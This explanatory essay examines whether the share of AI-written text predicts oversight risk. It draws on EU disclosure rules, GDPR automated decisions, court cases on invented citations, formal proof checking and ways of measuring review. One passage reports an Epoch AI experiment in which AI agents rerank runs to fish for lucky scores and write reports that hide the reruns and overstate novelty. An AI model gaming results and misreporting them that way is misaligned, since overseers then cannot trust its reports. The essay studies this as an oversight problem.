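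The Commission again looks at meaning more than at the number of words when deciding which text needs a machine-readable mark. Its guidelines treat AI translation and grammar correction as minor alterations that need no mark, but they require one for an AI summary. A translation is supposed to keep the original meaning even though it replaces every word, while a summary may reuse many of the original words but leave out an important exception.

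The only number in these rules concerns length. The code of practice accompanying Article 50 requires watermarks only in plain text longer than 200 tokens, because watermarking is too unreliable on shorter text. A 60-word emergency notice written entirely by AI can fall below that limit, while a long report with a few hundred AI-written words may exceed it.

Experts drafted the code for the Commission and finished it in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). According to Freshfields, the first draft required publishers to sort their content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The final version dropped that requirement but offers separate optional icons for AI-generated and AI-modified content.

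The code is weakest, at least for oversight, on record-keeping. Signatories outside the established media must name the person or organisation with editorial responsibility and describe how they organise review, but they don't have to record individual reviews. An earlier draft would have required the date of each review and a reference to the approved version. The lighter rule is understandable for a small publisher with hundreds of short items a week, but without those records, a regulator who doubts that anyone read a particular article may have little evidence beyond the editor's word that the exemption applies.

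### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions about people and doesn't mention text. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

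An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign every decision. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a version of this problem in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for details of the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the weighting was a trade secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

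If the score had counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its calculation to OQ, because it hadn't made a decision. The bank couldn't have explained it either, because it generally doesn't have that information. To close this gap, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

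According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal scholarship, it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the score. The ruling therefore doesn't make every score a decision. If a loan officer treats the score as one fact among several and often departs from it, Article 22 may not apply.

The share of machine-written text in a letter doesn't show whether a person made the decision. A bank clerk might look only at the score and then write a refusal by hand, so none of the letter is machine-written. A council officer might read an applicant's whole file, decide to award a grant and have AI write the letter, which is then entirely machine-written even though a person made the decision.

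How often people follow the score is a better guide, but an imperfect one. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. Its loan officers may be accepting whatever the software recommends, or they may be studying each file and finding that the score is usually right. An auditor could find out by giving the officers 100 low-scoring files with the scores removed. If they refused only 70, the score must have been changing many of their decisions. If they still refused 97, their agreement with it would be less worrying.

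European data protection authorities use a similar idea when they judge whether human involvement is genuine. Under their guidance, the involvement must be more than token, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. These requirements overlap with the conditions for accountability, but someone can meet them and still follow a score out of habit.

The Commission has proposed amending Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the change. In March 2026 a draft compromise between the EU's governments appeared to drop the proposal (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026), but the draft could still change before it becomes law.

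### Invented citations in court

Judges rely on lawyers to tell them accurately what earlier courts have decided. An invented case can waste the time of the court and the other side and, at worst, affect the judgment. Lawyers already had a duty not to mislead the court, and judges have mostly applied that duty to AI without writing a new rule.

*Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) is the leading English example. A homeless man had brought a claim against a London council, and his barrister's written argument cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI to write it. The High Court concluded that either she had included fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. It decided that either would amount to contempt of court, but referred her to her regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings.

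Nobody established how much of the argument, if any, AI had written, and the court didn't need to know. It held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before relying on them. It also said the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure lawyers do this.

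The court heard a second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, at the same time. Of the 45 cases cited in the claimant's documents, 18 did not exist. The claimant had done the legal research himself, using AI among other tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. The solicitor would have made the same mistake if his client had copied the cases from an unreliable book.

A single false citation can be enough to get a lawyer referred for discipline, even if it makes up very little of a brief. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a lawyer told a US federal appeals court that ChatGPT had suggested a case that turned out not to exist, and the court referred her to its disciplinary panel. A 20-word citation would be 0.4% of a 5,000-word brief.

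A more recent US case shows how hard it can be even to determine the share of machine-written text. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. He said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and then run the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He had not read the final version before filing it. The court fined him $10,000.

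The machine-written share could be near 100% or much lower, depending on whether one counted every word ChatGPT regenerated or only those it changed, but neither figure would have helped the lawyer. The court said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, "whether provided by generative AI or any other source". Having one AI system check another's work did not satisfy that duty, and it doesn't satisfy the EU's definition of human review either.

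Zhao and colleagues check for invented references, but the duty to read a case is more demanding. A search that finds a case's name won't reveal whether the case decided the opposite of what the brief claims.

### One report under five rules

The same report, 80% written by AI, could pass all five tests or fail nearly all of them. Suppose a property company with flats in Rotterdam and Chicago asks an engineer to report on damp, and AI writes 8,000 of the report's 10,000 words. The report describes a new ventilation valve and uses an automated score to rank which Rotterdam tenants should move out first. The company publishes the findings on its website without the tenants' names. Its lawyer in Chicago adds references to earlier cases and files that version with the court there.

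| Rule | Enough human contribution | Too little, at the same 80% |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright, for the AI-written part | The engineer chose passages from many drafts and arranged them creatively | She left the passages in the order the model produced them |
| US patent | She worked out how the valve would function, and AI described it | She asked for drier bathrooms, and the model designed the valve |
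| EU rule on published text | An expert checked the facts, and the company holds editorial responsibility | A colleague corrected the spelling |
| EU rule on automated decisions | Staff consider each household's situation and often depart from the ranking | Staff follow the ranking almost every time |
| Duty to the court | The lawyer read every case cited | The lawyer filed one invented case |

The patent row is the least certain, because the new guidance doesn't settle what happens when a person adopts a model's design. In the copyright row, the engineer (or the company, if it owns her work) has rights in the 2,000 words she wrote, whether or not the rest is protected.

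The results are also independent of each other. The engineer might have designed every part of the valve and deserve the patent, but if nobody checked the health advice on the next page, the company would still have to label the published report. Its lawyer might have read every case carefully, but the tenant's place in the ranking would still have come from a score.

Suppose the company tells the engineer to reduce the AI share to 20%, and she spends a week rewriting 6,000 words. She would gain copyright in more of the text, to the extent that her new wording is original, and she might notice some errors. But the model would still have designed the valve, the staff would still be following the ranking, and the invented case would still be in the court filing. The report would need a label until someone had checked its facts, including those in the 2,000 words still written by AI. Readers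 would have benefited more if she had spent the week reviewing the report.

### Rights and risk

Two of these five areas, copyright and patents, exist mainly to allocate rights, so they are a poor guide to risk. A person could write a guide to wild mushrooms without AI, recommend a poisonous species and own the copyright in every word. If AI wrote the same guide and an expert corrected it, the result would be much safer, but perhaps nobody would own the copyright. There is no reason for copyright law to change this, because its purpose isn't to protect readers from dangerous advice.

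That objection makes copyright much less useful as evidence about oversight, and patent law somewhat less useful, but it doesn't apply to the other three rules. The EU's disclosure rule is meant to reduce deception and manipulation. The Court of Justice says Article 22 is meant to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing. The duty to check citations protects courts and the people who appear before them. A low share of AI text is not a defence under any of these rules, which depend on whether someone examined the facts, how strongly a decision followed a score, and whether a lawyer read the cases.

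Lawmakers may avoid using the share of machine-written text because they can't measure it reliably. The law uses many crude numbers where measurement is easy, such as speed limits and blood-alcohol limits for drivers. An 80 km/h limit doesn't separate good drivers from bad ones, but the police can enforce it. AI detectors often disagree, so a legal limit on AI text would lead to constant disputes over the measurement. The absence of such a limit is therefore weaker evidence against the share as a proxy for oversight risk than it seems.

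But the court cases are hard to explain that way. A judge who finds an invented case could order the lawyer to hand over drafts and chat records, and could then treat heavy AI use as worse than light use. In *Ayinde* and *Noland*, the judges asked whether AI was involved, partly because the answer helped to show what had gone wrong and whether the lawyers were being honest. But the lawyers had a duty to check their citations whether or not they had used AI.

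None of this proves that the legal tests work. Researchers have recorded hundreds of court cases with AI-invented material, even though lawyers in all the countries concerned have some duty of honesty or care towards the court. A duty to check gives people a reason to be careful and gives the court someone to punish, but punishment usually comes after the filing has done some damage. The EU's exemption for reviewed text is only a few months old. To find out whether it identifies safer articles, researchers would need to compare error rates in texts that people had and hadn't reviewed, and the code of practice doesn't require publishers to keep the records needed to tell the two apart.

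## Task type, ease of checking and review as alternatives

Courts and regulators mostly ask what a text was for and whether anyone checked it. An organisation could likewise record the type of task, how easily someone can check the output, or how much checking people actually did, instead of the machine-written share. These measures are also proxies, so each should vary with the risk, rank cases correctly, hold across settings, add to what the overseer already knows, and keep working once people have a reason to manipulate it.

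### Task type

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. The researchers compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

On decision tasks, where people chose between fixed options, people working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. On creation tasks, where people produced open-ended content, they scored 0.19 above. That gain could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48 and only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation. But the difference between the two task types was statistically significant.

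These experiments measured performance rather than oversight, but in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a reviewer does.

Whether people or AI did better alone affected their combined performance more than the type of task did. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where AI was better, it fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone.

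One of the studies in the review used the same interface and the same pool of participants for several tasks. Its AI system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right about 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds. When people could see the AI's predictions, they were right about 69% of the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% of the birds, which was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

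The AI made a prediction for every review and every bird, so its share of the work was the same in both tasks. Task type doesn't distinguish them either, because both are decision tasks.

Later evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) was a larger test that used AI agents to find, read and pool experiments on generative AI, which had made up little of the first review. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few studies also tested the AI alone.

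The new analysis's main finding about task type is that AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, while the two were about equal on creation tasks. It doesn't settle whether combinations of people and AI still do better on creation tasks. If people are bad at overruling a system that is better than they are, the effect of human review on a given type of task will change as models improve, and a reviewer might improve the result this year but make it worse next year.

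Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The machine-written share doesn't show who handled which part. In a leaflet, for example, it doesn't show whether a pharmacist or a chatbot chose the dose.

Task labels take little work to apply, but they are coarse. Writing a leaflet counts as a creation task, even though the leaflet may include a choice with one right answer, such as the dose. Labelling passages instead of documents would help, as would marking everything that states a dose, a price, a deadline or a legal duty. That takes more work, and people can still manipulate the labels. If only "clinical" documents need a pharmacist's approval, someone in a hurry can file the leaflet under "general information".

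### Why checking can be cheap

Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains why some answers are so hard to find, using the example of someone at Meta looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But to check a proposed list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs of people. The check is equally quick and reliable whether the list came from an AI system, a person or a random draw.

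It works in only one direction, though. If the model replies that no such group exists, nobody knows a quick way to confirm that.

Mathematical proofs can also be much easier to check than to find. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets n variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves three of the variables. The hypothesis said that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(c × n) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Apart from a much smaller factor, the method in OpenAI's proof needs at most

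2^(k × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

steps, where k is a constant. The fraction log log n ÷ √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this number eventually falls below 2^(c × n) for any choice of c.

OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then, two other researchers had posted simpler proofs, and OpenAI had arranged for three experts, including the two who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, to verify and study its own proof.

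A high failure rate is tolerable when results are easy to check. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow notes that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems behind an earlier release of 722 mathematics manuscripts. If a reliable check catches every failed attempt, the failures waste computing time but mislead nobody. By contrast, a chatbot that got 90% of medicine doses wrong would endanger patients in a hospital that didn't check them.

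### When the easy check is the wrong one

AI also wrote the research reports in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, but they were much less trustworthy. Two AI agents each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a better way of training models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark was a recent human method that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Claude Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

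The agents' write-ups made the results look better. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention its own.

Luck can make a useless method look effective. If its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Anyone who retested the winning version on the same questions could get the same high score, so this easy check would not reveal the problem. A reviewer would have to know about the other nine runs to find it.

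The write-ups also described methods as novel when the agents' reasoning showed they had borrowed from existing work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, old or both. Researchers had to check every result by hand.

The proof and the research reports would both be nearly 100% machine-written. An overseer who knew how hard each was to check would have a much better idea of which to worry about.

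Even with formal proofs, people can check the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the code states something false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempt to prove it.

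A mismatch in the other direction is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in early October, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" and assumed the code proved the main theorem would be wrong about roughly one paper in eight.

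The Yang–Mills proof is an example of how experts review machine-written work. In late October, OpenAI announced an AI proof that a quantum theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed it. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones.

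Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Their committee found that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that it had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

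The committee also concluded that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas. Accountability for a text includes crediting its sources, so a proof with almost no risk of undetected error can still have an accountability problem.

Checking a text doesn't guarantee understanding it, either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he writes, "I had nothing." His review may well have been good enough to find errors, but he could not have explained the result.

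### What checking costs

Some checks are easy for a computer to run but take a lot of work to set up. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) introduces the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. If a ten-page proof has a factor of 20, a person or an AI system has to write 200 pages of formal proof before the computer can check it.

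Fortnow suspects that the factor is very large in his own field. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), he says that his explanation of a proof on paper left out the obvious fact that a computer can carry out a few simple operations in a reasonable time. This fact is very complicated to formalise in Lean. AI is making formalisation easier, and OpenAI released a formal version of a related result before he published the post.

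Size is another obstacle. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and when the mathematician it asked to look at the code tried to run the check, his computer ran out of memory. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For another AI-generated proof, Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that affect the theorem's meaning. A person would have to read those lines to be sure what the computer had verified.

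Most writing can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Software has automated tests, but a test covers only what its author thought of. A booking system could pass a test that cancelled appointments disappear from the calendar and still send patients reminders about them. Tests of AI models have similar gaps, since benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. When they gave models realistic tasks from their own workplace, the two leading models averaged 65%. Benchmarks can also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in one batch of reviews, Epoch AI verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed and lacked enough information to judge four others.

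Ease of checking does well on two of the requirements for a proxy. It is relevant to almost any kind of text, and it gives an overseer information that the document type often doesn't. But it has no natural unit. One person might rate a contract easy to check because it is short, while another rates it hard because few people understand it. An organisation could instead estimate how many minutes a competent person would need to confirm each important claim, and how often they would still be wrong.

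People could also improve the score without reducing the risk, for example by adding many easily confirmed facts to a report that contains one claim nobody can confirm.

A bigger weakness of using ease of checking is that an error can be easy to find and still get through. The nurse could have confirmed the dose in two minutes, and Deloitte's staff could have searched for the invented book. To predict whether an error will survive, an overseer also has to know what checking people did.

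### Supervised and unsupervised code

According to the blog post *Supervised vs Unsupervised Code*, Andrew Ambrosino, who leads work on the desktop app for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, argues that asking how much code AI writes is outdated when the answer approaches 100%. He thinks it is better to ask whether a person supervised the code and how many times that person steered it. He made these remarks in an interview on Lenny's Podcast. *Codex技术大佬亲自揭秘* (茄子, 2026), an edited Chinese transcript, dates the interview to 28 June 2026.

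The distinction is useful, even though Ambrosino works for a company that sells AI-written code and benefits from treating a share near 100% as normal. According to the Chinese transcript, as many as 90 teams at OpenAI may be building prototypes of the same feature at once, and much of the work now consists of selecting and combining them. People who try 90 prototypes and reject 89 have made an important decision, but the AI share of the surviving code could be 100% whether or not anyone made that decision.

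The blog post expands the idea into four levels. At the first, a developer approves or changes each suggestion as it appears. At the second, the agent writes a complete piece of code and a developer reviews it before it is added to the codebase. At the third, the agent works within set limits, such as a budget and a list of actions that need permission. At the fourth, the developer sets a goal and looks only at the final result. The post recommends tagging each code change with the permission setting the developer used, so a firm can report how much of its code came from each level.

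Recording task type, ease of checking and review would reveal differences that the share of machine-written text doesn't show. The post cites an Anthropic report in which engineers use AI in about 60% of their work but say they can "fully delegate" only 0–20% of tasks.

More supervision probably reduces errors, but the evidence that supervision predicts quality is weaker. The post attributes a drop in software stability to unsupervised AI code, but the data it cites compares different amounts of AI use, not different amounts of supervision.

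A permission setting also records what an agent may do without asking, not what a person read. A developer at the first level might approve 200 suggestions in an afternoon without thinking about any after the twentieth. Repetitive approvals can make people disengage, according to research quoted in the post. The post suggests asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo, such as changing a live database, and letting agents do reversible work alone. For text, this might mean an agent can redraft an internal note freely but needs approval before it emails 5,000 customers.

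Firms would also have to define "reviewed". *Codex主管Tibo*, by 龙玥, reports on a podcast interview in which Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said that every proposed code change at OpenAI must go through an AI security scan, which automatically blocks any change it flags. He thinks checks for correctness and security will become automatic, and that people should focus on what a change is for and whether it is worth making. A firm that adopted this approach could truthfully report that it reviews 100% of its code even if no person had read any of it.

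### Coverage, time and planted errors

Organisations can measure review in at least three ways. They can track coverage, which is the proportion of documents reviewed, or the time reviewers spend. To measure how well reviewers find errors, they can run a seeding test, which involves planting known errors in a text and counting how many the reviewers catch.

These measures can give conflicting rankings. Suppose two teams each produce 100 similar reports, with errors spread evenly among them, and each has 500 minutes for review. Team A reviews all 100 for 5 minutes each, and Team B reviews 40 for 12.5 minutes each. Although Team A covers more reports, it catches only 4 errors in a test with 20 planted errors per team, while Team B catches 14.

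| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 40% |
| Total review time | 500 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Planted errors caught in reviewed reports | 20% | 70% |
| Estimated share of all errors caught | 20% | 28% |

The last row is coverage multiplied by the catch rate. Team A has much higher coverage and both teams spend the same total time, but Team B catches more errors. Team B leaves 60 reports unread, so it would do worse if the serious errors were in those. If it chose its 40 reports by their purpose, it could do much better than 28%.

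Coverage is the easiest of the three measures to collect and also the easiest to inflate, since one click can mark an unread report as reviewed. It is most useful when it falls, because nobody has a reason to record a completed review as missing.

Review time is better at ruling out careful reading than at confirming it. Nobody can properly check a 6,000-word report in 40 seconds, but a reviewer who had it open for an hour may have read every line or been doing something else. A long review can also mean that the text was confusing. And if a firm sets a minimum review time, reviewers can meet it by leaving the report open without reading it.

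Reviewing a sample takes less work than reviewing everything, but a small sample can't rule out a low error rate. In their October analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues used an AI agent to recheck the numbers that another agent had extracted from 30 of the 420 papers, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. A random sample of 30 would include no faulty papers about 4% of the time if 10% of the 420 contained such an error, and about 21% of the time if 5% did. The check is therefore good evidence that fewer than 42 papers are faulty, but not that fewer than 21 are. This assumes that the checking agent notices every error, and the researchers acknowledge that models from different families may make similar mistakes.

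Planted errors can show how much a review misses. Suppose that an editor plants 20 errors in a long safety manual and keeps a list of them. The reviewers catch 15 of the planted errors and also find 30 real ones. They caught three-quarters of the planted errors, so if they caught three-quarters of the real ones as well, there were about 40 real errors:

real errors ≈ real errors found × (errors planted ÷ planted errors caught) = 30 × (20 ÷ 15) = 40

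About 10 real errors therefore remain. The editor then removes the five planted errors that the reviewers missed, so that the test doesn't make the manual worse.

The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find, which is often doubtful. An editor can easily plant a misspelt name or a wrong page number, but inventing a subtle misunderstanding of how a valve works is harder. If the reviewers were only half as good at catching real errors as planted ones, they caught 37.5% of the real ones, so the manual had about 80 real errors and 50 remain.

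Chance also makes the estimate imprecise when few errors are planted. Catching 15 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%, which would leave between 4 and 26 real errors undetected. Planting 200 and catching 150 would narrow that range to between 7 and 14, but few editors would want to insert 200 errors into a safety manual and then remove them.

Two reviewers who work separately can produce a similar estimate without planting anything. If one finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 16 are on both lists, the second reviewer found two-thirds of the errors on the first reviewer's list. If she found the same share of all the errors, her 20 are two-thirds of the total, which is 30. The two lists together contain 28, so about two remain. This estimate is usually too low, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and may both miss the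 subtle ones.

Of all these measures, seeding comes closest to oversight risk because it estimates how many errors got through. It doesn't measure how much harm those errors would do, or any influence on the writer. If an organisation pays reviewers a bonus for catching planted errors, they may also learn to recognise the editor's inventions. Writing 20 believable errors might take half a day, and the result applies only to those reviewers and that kind of text.

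### The share as a first filter

A measure that takes seconds could still help decide where to do the slow checking. For example, a hospital trust might have 1,000 leaflets, 50 of them with a serious error, and pharmacists with time to review only 200. The trust knows how much of each leaflet AI wrote and whether the leaflet states a dose. The figures below are invented to show what a filter has to do.

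| How the trust chooses 200 leaflets | Faulty leaflets it can expect among them |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 10 |
| At random from the 400 that AI mostly wrote, which include 30 faulty ones | 15 |
| At random from the 250 that state a dose, which include 40 faulty ones | 32 |
| All 120 that state a dose and contain any AI text, which include 30 faulty ones, then 80 of the other 130 that state a dose | 36 |

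In this example, the share is a better guide than chance but much worse than knowing what the leaflet contains. Once the trust has selected leaflets by content, knowing whether AI was involved improves the selection a little, but the trust doesn't need to know how much of the text AI wrote. With different figures, the share could be the better guide, for instance if most of the faulty leaflets were long documents that nobody had looked at since a chatbot produced them.

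The filter should only add documents to the review pile. If the trust exempted every leaflet with less than 10% machine-written text, it would exempt the nurse's. A filter also saves work only if it leaves some documents out. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of proposed code changes eventually had an AI label, so reviewing only the labelled ones would have saved little work.

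A label might also help by changing how people read. Johnson marks AI use to make reviewers more suspicious, and would rather accept their bias against AI than risk a cursory review. Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied commented slightly more on labelled changes, but they may not have caught more errors.

Research on news readers suggests that labels affect trust, but lower trust does not necessarily lead to more careful reading. A reader who trusts an article less might check the facts or might stop reading. Johnson describes a study in which 80% of readers wanted news organisations to disclose AI-generated articles, but readers trusted an article less when it was labelled. The loss of trust disappeared when the article listed its sources.

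Johnson links each technical term in his documentation to its official reference page, sometimes with more than 30 links on one page. He started doing this to catch invented terms, since a term with no reference page might not exist. Links like these can help oversight by making the text easier to check, but they can also weaken it by reassuring readers who never open them.

An organisation could test its own labels by planting the same 20 errors in every copy of a text, labelling a random half of the copies as AI-assisted, and comparing the shares of errors that reviewers catch with and without the label. It should also include a group of reviewers who never see labels on any text, because people who are used to labels may assume an unlabelled text is safe and read it less carefully than they did before.
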